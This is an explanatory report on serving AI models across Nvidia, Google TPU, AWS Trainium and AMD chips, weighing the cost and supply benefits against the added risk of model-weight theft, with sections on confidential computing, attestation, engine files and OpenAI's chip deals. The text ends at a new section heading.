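# Serving AI models on Nvidia, TPU, Trainium and AMD chips: savings and risks to model weights

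## What a serving stack contains and what each chip family adds

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's consent. To answer users' requests, a developer loads the weights onto accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic of AI models. This is called inference, or serving. The main chip families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) Trainium chips and AMD's Instinct GPUs. Each family has one designer and a shared toolchain, meaning the compilers, libraries and debugging tools used to turn model code into programs for the chip.

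Large developers increasingly run the same model on more than one chip family. Chips are scarce, and a buyer with a second source gets more of them and can bargain harder over the price. But each family has its own serving stack, which is everything between the stored weights and an answer: servers, drivers, compiler, serving software and the people who maintain them. Each additional stack is another place where a thief could steal the weights.

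### Hosts, accelerators and kernels

A host, which is an ordinary server, directs the accelerator. The host's processor (CPU) fetches files, receives requests and sends work to the accelerator. The host has its own memory, and the accelerator has separate high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the chip. According to Neuron Science's *Hardware Accelerators for Generative AI*, accelerators do not compute directly on data in the host's memory because it is too slow. The host's memory serves as a staging area, and the weights stay in HBM while the model runs.

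The programs that run on an accelerator are called kernels (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). A kernel performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The programmer must choose which of the chip's engines to use, how to split the tables so that each piece fits in the chip's small internal memory, and when to load the next piece. Those choices depend on the chip, so a kernel written for Trainium can't be used on a TPU.

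Developers write most model code in higher-level frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX, and a compiler translates it. For TPUs that compiler is XLA, which, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, optimises the graph of computations for the hardware. The compiler produces a compiled artifact, a file for one chip family. Some artifacts contain the weights as well as instructions, and these need the same protection as the weights themselves.

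### From encrypted storage to the chip

A careful developer keeps the finished weights encrypted in cloud storage and the key in a separate key management system (KMS). When a new server starts, it fetches the weight files. Nvidia describes the usual route as two steps, from storage to the host's memory and then to the accelerator's memory, often with an extra stop on the server's local disk when the files come from the cloud. On Microsoft's cloud, the default loader also downloads the full model to disk before reading it into the GPU (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's engineers treat this disk copy as wasted time, and a newer streaming loader skips it. The copy also gives security teams another full set of weights to encrypt or erase on every server that has loaded the model.

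The route also varies with the hardware. *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) reports that the chips in Trainium2 servers can read the local disks without going through the CPU.

Encryption protects the weights for only the first part of this journey. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, says that inference requires full decryption because the chip multiplies the actual values, and methods for computing on encrypted numbers are too immature for models of this size. In a conventional deployment, the weights are therefore readable in the host's memory, on the link to the accelerator and in HBM. According to *Security Model*, a document about the AI company Cohere's hosted service, an infrastructure provider (the company that runs the machines) can read anything in host memory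 unless confidential computing prevents it.

Confidential computing is hardware protection meant to hide data from the operator while the data is in use. The CPU sets aside a protected area, often a whole virtual machine, encrypts its memory and blocks reads by the operating system and the operator's management software. Before the KMS releases a key into that area, the hardware has to prove what is running there. This proof is called attestation. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out, it goes roughly like this:

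1. The hardware computes hashes (short fingerprints) of the software as it loads.
2. The program in the protected area creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report with the hashes and the public key in it.
3. The KMS checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.
4. If they match, the KMS encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. The host relays the message but cannot open it.

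These protections have to cover both the CPU and the GPU. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out that protecting the CPU is not enough, because weights also pass through GPU memory. The host still needs its own protected area when the GPU is protected, because the process on the CPU handles the weights unencrypted, as a Stanford group working with Nvidia's H100 explained in Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025).

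Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend protection to the accelerator. Some accelerators, including Nvidia's, have their own protection and accept encrypted weights. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Summary*, when this feature is on, the operator can launch the service but cannot read the model. If an accelerator lacks such features, the developer can attach it to the CPU's protected area, but the weights then cross to the chip unencrypted. The two companies concede that this arrangement is not completely secure.

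So the protection available depends partly on the chip family. AMD lists a trusted execution environment, the technical name for a protected area, among the features of its newest GPU. Google still listed its TPU for confidential inference, the 8tx, as "coming soon" in November 2026. This difference matters most for the most dangerous models, since the research organisation RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at the top two of its five security levels. Even with every protection switched on, any code running inside the protected area can read the weights. That code includes large libraries such as PyTorch, any of which may have flaws.

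### One trillion parameters on five chips

A parameter is one of the model's learned numbers, and storing it more precisely takes more memory. Training commonly uses 16 bits per number. For serving, developers often round to 8 or 4 bits, which loses some accuracy but saves memory. Rounding also speeds up answers, because accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data from HBM. Four bits allow only sixteen different values, so the common 4-bit formats give each small block of numbers a shared scale factor.

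4-bit formats differ between chips. Nvidia has one called NVFP4, and AMD uses MXFP4. Trainium3 supports MXFP4 but Trainium2 does not, according to AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*. A 4-bit version of a model made for one chip may therefore need another conversion to run well on a different one.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, has 1,000 GB of weights. No current chip in the four families holds that much, so the developer has to shard the weights, which means splitting them into pieces and storing one on each chip. The minimum number of chips is 1,000 GB divided by the memory per chip, rounded up. That is 11 chips with 96 GB each, 6 with 192 GB, or 3 with 432 GB.

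Real chips come in almost exactly these sizes. AWS and Google state memory in gibibytes (GiB), which are about 7% larger than gigabytes. Because of this difference, one fewer chip is needed on both Trainium2 and Google's TPU7x, known as Ironwood. The capacities below come from AWS, Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, Nvidia and AMD.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Fewest chips for 1 TB | Weights on each |
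|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Trainium2 | 96 GiB (103 GB) | 10 | 100 GB |
| AWS Trainium3 | 144 GiB (155 GB) | 7 | 143 GB |
| Google TPU7x (Ironwood) | 192 GiB (206 GB) | 5 | 200 GB |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 4 | 250 GB |
| AMD Instinct MI455X | 432 GB | 3 | 333 GB |

All of these chips except Trainium2 are recent. In November 2026, Ironwood was the newest TPU that Google's customers could rent. Rubin is in full production, and AMD launched the MI455X in July 2026. Memory sizes will keep changing, even within a chip family. The next two TPUs have 216 GB and 288 GB, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*.

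The chip counts are minimums, because a model also needs working memory, chiefly for the intermediate results stored for each conversation, and operators rent out chips in fixed groups. Google offers Ironwood in groups of 4, 8, 16 and upwards, so a model that needs five chips has to use eight. Software treats each Ironwood chip as two devices, so splitting the model evenly across eight chips gives 16 pieces of 62.5 GB. A standard Trainium2 server has 16 chips, so each chip's piece is also 62.5 GB. The Ironwood and Trainium2 pieces would still not be interchangeable, because each toolchain arranges the numbers to suit its own chip's arithmetic units.

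Nvidia's *Fast Model Weight Loading* reports measurements from serving Kimi-K2.7-Code, a trillion-parameter model with 4-bit weights, on 16 H100 GPUs in two servers. The weights would take 500 GB at exactly 4 bits each, but the files took 554 GiB (595 GB), presumably because they include scale factors and some layers at higher precision. Each GPU held 36.96 GiB, more than an even sixteenth of the files (34.6 GiB), probably because every GPU needs its own copy of certain small parts. Eight H100s, with 80 GB each, would have had room for the files but very little else.

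Many loaders read one common file and split the weights as they load them, so each such arrangement doesn't always need its own file in storage. Nvidia's streaming loader, for instance, reads the widely used Safetensors format directly, while a rival tool, Tensorizer, needs the weights converted to its own format first. A thief who takes a converted file from disk gets a complete copy of the weights, whereas the memory of one chip yields only a fragment. This gives only modest protection, because the chips that hold the other fragments usually sit in the same server or the one next to it, under the same administrators.

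### Copies, families and operators

Three numbers tend to rise as a service grows, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

The first is the number of copies of the weights. Each replica is a group of chips that holds a full set of weights and answers requests independently of the others. *Stream Model Weights to NVIDIA GPU (vLLM) from Azure Blob Storage* (Deshmukh and Sethuraman, 2026) lists server failures, software rollouts and traffic spikes as occasions when a new replica has to load the weights again. The number of copies therefore grows with demand. One rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has 20.7 TB of memory, enough for twenty copies of the 1 TB model if no working memory is set aside, and a popular model could fill many racks.

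The machines holding those copies can all run the same approved software, so the design work is needed only once, and the machines repeat the checks at each load. More copies still mean more hardware to guard. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies with the same key, since anyone who gets that key can decrypt every copy it protects.

A new chip family, by contrast, adds another toolchain even if it carries a tiny share of the traffic. The toolchain comes with drivers and firmware whose flaws somebody has to track and patch, and the new family also requires specialists who need access to debug it. It also adds build servers, the machines that compile the serving software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call these servers an extremely attractive target, because malicious code that an attacker plants there will run where the weights are readable.

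Each cloud operator a developer adds brings staff who can touch the machines, administrators who can reconfigure them, and developer accounts that an attacker can hijack. In the white paper's example, an attacker who takes over a developer's AWS administrator account can find the encrypted weights in storage and the key that protects them, edit the key's access policy and decrypt the weights. This attack doesn't require a flaw in any chip. The developer also has to judge what each new operator's staff can do, which is hard to verify from outside. An outside firm has, however, reviewed Amazon's claims about the system that underlies AWS's servers.

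A useful unit for counting is the distinct stack, which is one chip family run by one operator. A developer that rents Nvidia GPUs from two clouds has two stacks. If it adds TPUs at one of those clouds, it has three. If its traffic then grows tenfold on the same chips and clouds, it has about ten times as many copies of the weights but still three stacks.

| What grows | What causes it | Security work that repeats |
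|---|---|---|
| Copies | Traffic, failures, rollouts | Attestation and key release at each load, logging, erasing leftover files, guarding more machines |
| Families | A chip from another designer | Reviewing and patching drivers, firmware and compiler; securing build servers; vetting specialists |
| Operators | Another company running machines | Securing accounts and key policies, contract terms, checking staff access |
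| Distinct stacks | A new pairing of family and operator | Confirming that the chip's protections are on at that operator, keeping the list of approved software hashes, network rules, intrusion tests |

Stacks can share some security costs, so securing three costs less than three times as much as securing one. Suppose a year of security work costs *f* per chip family, *o* per operator and *s* per stack, leaving aside the cost of the copies. The developer with three stacks then pays 2*f* + 2*o* + 3*s*, compared with *f* + *o* + *s* for a single stack. Adding a second cloud with the same chips costs another *o* + *s*, and adding a second chip family at a cloud already in use costs another *f* + *s*.

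The Substack author elsiejang1 argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that a developer's weights are no safer than the worst-protected chip or data center that holds them. If anything, this understates the risk of a mixed fleet. A thief needs to succeed only once, so the weakest stack determines the minimum effort needed to steal the weights, and every other stack gives the thief another chance. Adding a better-protected stack lowers the risk only if the developer then removes the weights from a worse one.

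## OpenAI: from reliance on Nvidia to several chip suppliers

For years, OpenAI relied almost exclusively on Nvidia's GPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Since October 2025 it has signed agreements for chips from AMD, Cerebras and Amazon and designed a chip of its own. According to press reports, it now plans to buy Google's TPUs too. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) gives three motives for designing a chip, which also apply to buying from these other suppliers: more computing capacity, lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia.

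A developer that can use several kinds of chip can get more capacity by buying whichever is available. It can also lower its costs by using chips that produce the same answers for less money. Depending less on Nvidia gives it bargaining power, because Nvidia has more reason to please a customer who could leave. The security risk of these benefits differs, because the developer has to put its weights on the new chips to get extra capacity or lower costs from them but may be able to bargain without doing so.

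### The AMD agreement and its warrant

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's Instinct GPUs over several years and hardware generations. AI companies state the size of large chip purchases in terms of electrical power. The first gigawatt, using the MI450 series, was to start in the second half of 2026. AMD also gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares, as OpenAI (2025) announced. The price is one cent per share, according to AMD's securities filing.

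OpenAI has to earn the AMD shares in batches. It gains the right to the first batch when the first gigawatt is in place, and to the others as its purchases grow towards 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, the last being $600, and OpenAI has to meet technical and commercial milestones.

The warrant works as a rebate on the chips:

effective price = cash paid − shares vested × (AMD's share price − $0.01)

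AMD's management expected the agreement to bring in well over $100 billion, according to VectorShift's summary of AMD's results, although the figure in the original announcement was only "tens of billions". Every $100 of AMD's share price adds $16 billion to the value of the full warrant, or 16% of a $100 billion bill. At $600 a share, the warrant would be worth $96 billion, nearly the whole cost of the chips. At lower share prices, OpenAI gets fewer shares and each is worth less, so the rebate could be small.

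AMD's other shareholders pay for this rebate because the new shares dilute theirs, while AMD's invoice prices stay the same. The accounting effect of customer warrants was a main topic of AMD's November 2026 earnings call, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). The important condition for OpenAI is that the shares vest only with deployment at scale, so a test cluster would not earn it any.

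OpenAI expected to start bringing Helios, AMD's rack of 72 MI455X GPUs, online in the fourth quarter of 2026 and to speed up deployment through 2027, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). On AMD's November call, chief executive Lisa Su said the first Helios racks were already running models and workloads for OpenAI and four other customers (杨, *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量*, 2026).

At $100 billion for 6 gigawatts, one gigawatt costs about $17 billion. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) put the price of a rack at $5 million to $5.5 million, so a gigawatt would take a little over 3,000 racks. AMD's entire data center business, including ordinary server processors, took in $8.5 billion in the third quarter, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). OpenAI's first gigawatt will therefore probably take well into 2027.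 The security work can't wait that long, because even one rack creates a new stack and, with 31 TB of memory, has room for about thirty copies of a 1 TB model.

### Cerebras, Trainium and Jalapeño

Cerebras builds each of its processors from a whole silicon wafer and keeps the memory on the wafer, which lets models answer very quickly. OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028. In February it began serving GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small and fast coding model, on Cerebras hardware. That month OpenAI also signed a commitment to buy about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, as part of a deal in which Amazon invests up to $50 billion in OpenAI. The commitment does not by itself show that OpenAI's models already run on Trainium.

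OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, is for inference only. OpenAI did the core design, and Broadcom, a chip company that also helps Google make TPUs, contributed its expertise. OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June with plans for gigawatt-scale deployment. In August it published test results on three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The tests used InferenceX, a public benchmark from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000 (a token is a word or part of a word). The table gives the figures from OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), with Jalapeño first in each pair. The last column is the peak throughput per kilowatt multiplied by each chip's power rating.

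| Model | Nvidia system | Tokens per second per kW | End-to-end latency | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 vs 44,960 | 1.03 s vs 1.80 s | 59,800 vs 54,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 670B | GB300 | 19,641 vs 11,781 | 1.65 s vs 5.99 s | 13,700 vs 16,500 |
| Kimi K2.5 1T | GB300 | 18,195 vs 11,862 | 1.56 s vs 5.31 s | 12,700 vs 16,600 |

Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt. However, it is rated at 700 watts, compared with 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300, and each Jalapeño chip handled fewer tokens than a GB300 on both larger models. Whether it saves money therefore depends on what each chip costs to make, and the results don't include cost per token.

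OpenAI ran these tests itself, against Nvidia's Blackwell systems, which Rubin is now replacing. The models in the tests also generated one token at a time, while many production services answer faster by guessing several tokens ahead and then checking them. Still, SemiAnalysis agreed that, on several open models, Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip that SemiAnalysis had been able to test.

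Porting takes work here too, because each new model family needs new kernels on Jalapeño. With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the team got three models outside the original plan running well within two months. If AI keeps shortening that work, engineering effort will be less of a reason to stay with one chip family, and security will be a relatively larger concern in adding another.

OpenAI planned to begin deploying its Jalapeño chip by the end of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that the company expected only a limited number of systems that year. In the same article, Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, said the company's supply includes Cerebras, Nvidia and AMD as well as Jalapeño.

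### Google's TPUs

By mid-2025, OpenAI was renting TPUs through Google Cloud, hoping to make inference cheaper. Google did not rent its most powerful TPUs to OpenAI, a rival, Reuters reported, citing The Information. OpenAI then confirmed that it was testing TPUs but had no plans to deploy them at scale, according to GuruFocus' *OpenAI Passes on Google's TPUs for Now*.

In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips* reported the planned purchase, citing one unnamed person. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google's Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) also cited one unnamed person and said the final terms were not yet known. OpenAI and Google declined to comment to Bloomberg. A few days later, LeMagIT's *L'idée discutable d'OpenAI d'acheter des puces à Google Cloud* (2026) reported that OpenAI had half-confirmed the plan. The article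 said that OpenAI wants more computing time to resell online, but it doubted that this would be profitable.

OpenAI may be able to use TPUs outside Google's own data centers. Oracle, which already supplies OpenAI with computing capacity, will offer them in its cloud from 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). If OpenAI used TPUs at both Google and Oracle, it would have two new stacks.

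| Chips | Agreement or plan | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | Continuing large purchases | Deployed for training and inference |
| AMD Instinct | 6 gigawatts | First racks running, most of the capacity still to come |
| Cerebras | 750 megawatts through 2028 | Deployed for at least one model |
| AWS Trainium | About 2 gigawatts | Signed |
| Jalapeño | Gigawatt scale over several generations | Tested, with first deployment due by the end of the year |
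| Google TPU | Purchase with no published terms | Reported, after earlier tests on rented chips |

### Different chips from the same factories

This list offers limited protection against shortages because its suppliers depend on many of the same manufacturers. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes the processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It also makes Jalapeño, on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. The four main families all need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in large volumes. They also need advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor closely enough to work at full speed. Cerebras uses neither, but TSMC makes its wafers too. An earthquake or a blockade that stopped TSMC would cut off new chips from every supplier in the table.

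Being able to use a second chip family does help a single developer in an ordinary shortage. TSMC and the memory makers divide their output among chip designers, so a developer that can use AMD's GPUs as well as Nvidia's can buy from both companies' shares. In the short run this doesn't increase the world's total supply, so most of the chips that developer gains would otherwise have gone to others.

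Customers are also booking the other chip designers' shares of manufacturing capacity. According to SemiAnalysis, more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to the AI developer Anthropic, not counting the many TPUs it rents. AMD depends on the same outside manufacturers, and AMD (2025) listed their capacity and the supply of materials among the risks to its OpenAI agreement. AMD may be more exposed than Nvidia to a memory shortage, because its MI455X needs 50% more memory than Nvidia's Rubin GPU.

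Electricity can run short before chips do. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reports that power was Google's main bottleneck in deploying TPUs in late 2025. Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3* quotes Su on planning several quarters ahead with OpenAI to secure power and components. When power is the limit, another chip family helps only if it does more work per watt. This is the best argument for Jalapeño, although the gain for a whole data center will differ from the gain in chip ratings, because servers, networks and cooling use power too.

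### What an answer costs on a TPU and on an Nvidia GPU

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 7 September 2026) gives the first third-party InferenceX results for Google's Ironwood TPU. It compares the TPU with Nvidia's B200 and B300 on Qwen3.5 397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 8-bit weights on all three chips. The costs are in dollars per million tokens, input and output together.

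| Speed of service | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens per second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

Most of Ironwood's advantage comes from cheaper hardware. At a slower speed of 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood processed only 5% more tokens than a B200 but 50% more per dollar, which implies that an hour on the B200 cost about 43% more than one on Ironwood. In that test, Ironwood users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for an answer to begin, compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300.

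Nvidia won some of the comparisons. The B200 was cheaper at response times around 30 seconds. Nvidia also keeps its lead with 4-bit weights, because Ironwood has no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's 72-GPU GB300 racks delivered about 30% more per dollar than Ironwood over the middle range of response times when separate groups of chips processed prompts and generated answers. Google uses this technique internally, but its software for outside customers did not yet support it well.

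These costs are SemiAnalysis's estimates of what a large buyer would pay to own and run the hardware, not quoted prices. They depend on hundreds of hours of engineering on kernels and serving software, much of it by Google's staff. OpenAI would have to repeat some of that work for its own models, and the result could favour either chip. On this evidence, TPUs can save a developer roughly 10% to 50%, depending on the chip they replace and the speed of service, but for some uses they save nothing.

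### How an alternative lowers the price of the chips a buyer keeps

Suppose a developer serves the Qwen model on Nvidia B200s for $0.222 per million tokens and could serve it on TPUs for $0.181. If its software runs only on Nvidia GPUs, the lower TPU cost gives it little leverage in a negotiation, because switching would take months of porting. Once the software also runs on TPUs, Nvidia has to bring the developer's cost down by $0.041, or 18%, to match the TPU cost. The $0.222 also covers electricity and buildings, so if hardware makes up 70% of the cost, Nvidia has to lower its price by about 26%. The developer then saves on every Nvidia GPU it buys, even if it never buys a TPU.

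A threat to switch to TPUs gives a buyer leverage over Nvidia only if it is believable. TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on Google's TPU going external* (2025), a summary of an interview with SemiAnalysis's founder, puts the market for TPUs outside Google at roughly ten sophisticated customers. TPUs also need racks three times the standard width and Google's own liquid cooling, so a buyer without a suitable building cannot switch quickly. The threat is weaker still in a shortage, because Google may have no TPUs to spare and Nvidia can sell the GPUs to someone else.

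Patel and colleagues made the best-known estimate of how much a customer can save by threatening to switch from Nvidia to another supplier. In November 2025 they wrote that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its whole Nvidia fleet before deploying any TPUs. They explained that Nvidia prefers to invest in its customers rather than cut prices, because lower profit margins would alarm its shareholders. The Decoder, however, described the saving as a discount that OpenAI had negotiated by threatening to switch.

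The 30% can be reconstructed from the deal that Nvidia and OpenAI announced in September 2025. As Wccftech described it, Nvidia was to invest $100 billion and OpenAI was to receive 10 gigawatts' worth of chips. That is $10 billion of investment per gigawatt. A month earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that Nvidia's part of a one-gigawatt data center costs about $35 billion. The investment therefore equals about 29% of that cost.

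This calculation counts the whole investment as a rebate, which is too generous. Nvidia was to get OpenAI shares for its money. The deal would have given OpenAI useful funding, but it would have made the chips cheaper only if Nvidia paid more for the shares than they were worth. The investment also shrank. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $30 billion from Nvidia, which would be about 9% of the hardware cost for the same 10 gigawatts, even if all of it counted as a rebate. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI paid 30% less for its GPUs, though it suggests that Nvidia was willing to offer a lot to keep OpenAI as a customer.

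It is also unclear how much of this was due to the TPUs. According to a Wall Street Journal account summarised by Wccftech, talks between Nvidia and OpenAI had stalled in the summer of 2025, and Huang returned to them after reports that OpenAI might use TPUs. That timing is consistent with TPUs giving OpenAI bargaining power, but OpenAI was already using some AMD GPUs by then, and Nvidia had other reasons to want its largest customers well funded. Nvidia told Wccftech that it does not require the companies it invests in to use its technology.

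### A working port or a second stack in production

If the TPUs did bring Nvidia back to negotiations, they did so even though OpenAI had no production stack for them. OpenAI had tested rented TPUs of the weaker kind and said publicly that it would not deploy them at scale. So a working port, measured results and the supplier's belief that the buyer could follow through were apparently enough for a first negotiation.

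A port to another supplier's chips loses its value if nobody maintains it, because every new model needs new kernels and measurements. A supplier that never sees an order placed elsewhere will also eventually stop worrying about losing business. A developer can address both problems by placing occasional small orders with other suppliers, perhaps for work that doesn't involve its best models. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, expected OpenAI to gain pricing leverage if it added TPUs, according to GIXtools' *OpenAI tests Google TPUs amid rising inference cost concerns*. Judging by the 2025 timeline, much of that leverage may have come before then.

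OpenAI could have obtained the better terms from Nvidia just by porting its models to other suppliers' chips. Everything else it has gained or hopes to gain from its new suppliers depends on deploying their hardware. The shares in the AMD warrant vest only as OpenAI installs AMD hardware, and extra supply and cheaper answers require running models on the new chips in production.

Such a port requires little access to secret weights. Speed on a chip depends mainly on the model's size and structure, so engineers can measure it with an open-weight model of similar design or with random numbers in place of the weights. The published tests of Jalapeño and Ironwood both used open-weight models. Engineers eventually need the real weights to check that answers remain accurate, but they can do this on a few closely guarded machines. The ported code still needs protection, because anyone who steals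 it can learn the model's design.

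## Nvidia: CUDA, prebuilt engines and confidential computing

Developers who add a second chip family usually start from Nvidia's, so Nvidia's serving stack is the baseline for the other three. It is built on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, which includes a compiler, drivers and libraries of ready-made kernels.

When PyTorch code multiplies two tables of numbers on an Nvidia GPU, it usually calls a kernel from cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for that purpose. Another library, NCCL, moves data between GPUs. Nvidia compiles these libraries before shipping them. Developers can also compile their own kernels in advance, often to an intermediate code called PTX, which the driver later translates for the particular GPU. None of these files needs to contain weights, because the host passes each kernel the GPU memory addresses of its data.

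Serving software runs on top of these libraries. The main programs are vLLM and SGLang, which are open source, and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. They batch requests, run the model and manage the memory that each conversation uses. Larger services can add Nvidia's Dynamo, which spreads requests over many servers. Nvidia says Dynamo can send a request to a server that already has the earlier part of the conversation in memory, and can use separate GPUs to process prompts and generate answers. Nvidia's older Triton Inference Server also serves many other kinds of model.

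These programs do part of their preparation only when they start on a GPU. An autotuner times several kernels that do the same job and keeps the fastest. The program may also record a CUDA graph, which lets the host start a sequence of kernels with one command. Without a graph, the host launches each kernel separately. The 36-layer test program in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) needed about 181 launches for each step, in which it produced one more token for every request in the batch. Each launch took 3.45 microseconds normally and several times as long under confidential computing.

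### When an engine file contains the weights

TensorRT, Nvidia's compiler for finished models, does more of this work in advance. It merges operations, chooses the fastest kernels and writes the result to an engine file, also called a plan. A normal engine contains the weights as well as the instructions.

Large language models now depend less on engines. Nvidia made a PyTorch-based route the default in release 1.0 of TensorRT-LLM, and Mintlify's *TensorRT LLM* lists the engine route as legacy. A developer on the newer route loads ordinary weight files and may have no engines. Developers who still build engines have to keep track of which ones contain weights.

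A developer can put new weights into a finished engine, which Nvidia calls refitting. This skips the slow search for the best kernels and is typically 80–95% faster than a full rebuild, according to PyTorch's *Weight Refit*. Refitting also allows weight-stripped engines, which get most of their weights only when the service first starts. For one small sample model, stripping cuts the file from about 51 MB to 2.3 MB. Nvidia's *Refitting an Engine* explains that TensorRT strips only the weights it can leave out without slowing the model, so some may stay in the file.

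By default, the build server still needs the weights to make a stripped engine, because TensorRT optimises the engine on the assumption that it will later receive exactly the weights used in the build. Nvidia also offers a method that replaces most weights with empty placeholders, for which the server needs only their type and number. Nvidia presents this as a way to save memory, but it would also let a developer build engines on machines that never hold most of the weights.

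Nvidia's instructions for stripped engines end with saving the complete engine, weights included, for later use. Following that step puts another full copy of the weights on the disk of every server that loads the model, which undoes much of the benefit. Refitting the engine at every start avoids the extra copy but makes startup slower.

Build systems can create even more copies of the weights. An engine normally works only with the version of TensorRT that built it, and PyTorch describes a cache that reuses earlier engines. If such a cache held unstripped engines of a 1 TB model for three TensorRT versions, it would contain three full copies of the weights.

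Engines also need protection against tampering. A version-compatible engine, which works with other TensorRT releases, carries a copy of Nvidia's runtime code. According to Nvidia's *Advanced Topics*, TensorRT loads that code and runs it inside the serving program. An attacker who replaces the engine file can therefore run code on a machine where the weights are readable, even if the original engine contained no weights.

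Build servers, engine caches and file stores may thus need the same protection as the weights, depending on what they hold:

| File | When it appears | Weights inside | Protect against |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA libraries and serving software | Before deployment | None | Tampering |
| Full engine | Before deployment | All | Theft and tampering |
| Weight-stripped engine | Before deployment | Few | Tampering, and theft if the model's design is secret |
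| Engine saved after refitting | First start on a server | All | Theft and tampering |

### Moving encrypted weights to the GPU

Nvidia's confidential computing protects the weights as they move from the host to the GPU. It requires a CPU that can run a protected virtual machine, such as an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV-SNP.

The GPU cannot read that machine's private memory directly. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the usual method of transferring data. The GPU driver runs inside the protected machine, encrypts each block of data and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the GPU can reach. The GPU copies the block, decrypts it and stores it in a protected part of its own memory. The operator can read the bounce buffer, but the data there is encrypted. Each block has a tag that reveals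 any change. Both sides count the blocks, so the GPU rejects an old one that an attacker resends.

Nvidia relies on access control to protect weights once they are in GPU memory. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) examined the H100 in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* and concluded that it blocks outside access to the protected region of memory but does not encrypt that region. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, and Nvidia considers it impractical to open the package and read the memory. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory on the newer B200, but they measured speed and assumed the security, so their paper is weak evidence that Nvidia now encrypts this memory.

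A faster method encrypts the link in hardware and removes the bounce buffer. It needs a Blackwell GPU and a CPU that supports the same standards. Asad and Grunseid's test system, built in 2026, still lacked the hardware and driver support for this.

### Checking the GPU before releasing the key

Attestation has to cover the GPU as well as the CPU. Nvidia burns a private key into each GPU during manufacture, and neither software nor the host can read it, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Combining the H100 procedure that Gu and colleagues reconstructed with the key-release design in Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* gives this sequence:

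1. The GPU starts and accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
2. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive separate keys from it for commands and for data.
3. A program in the protected virtual machine collects five certificates that link the GPU to Nvidia, and asks an Nvidia service whether any of them is no longer valid.
4. The GPU signs a report with 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. The program compares these with the values that Nvidia publishes for that version.
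5. The virtual machine sends the evidence about the CPU and the GPU to a key broker, which has it checked against the developer's policy and, if it passes, fetches the key from the KMS. Nvidia's own attestation service can check the GPU's part.

The check normally happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow down individual requests. But it makes the security of every deployment depend partly on Nvidia. An attacker who could sign firmware as Nvidia, or add false values to the published list, could get a compromised GPU through the check. Renting from another cloud would not reduce that risk, because the GPUs there depend on the same signatures.

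### From one GPU to a rack

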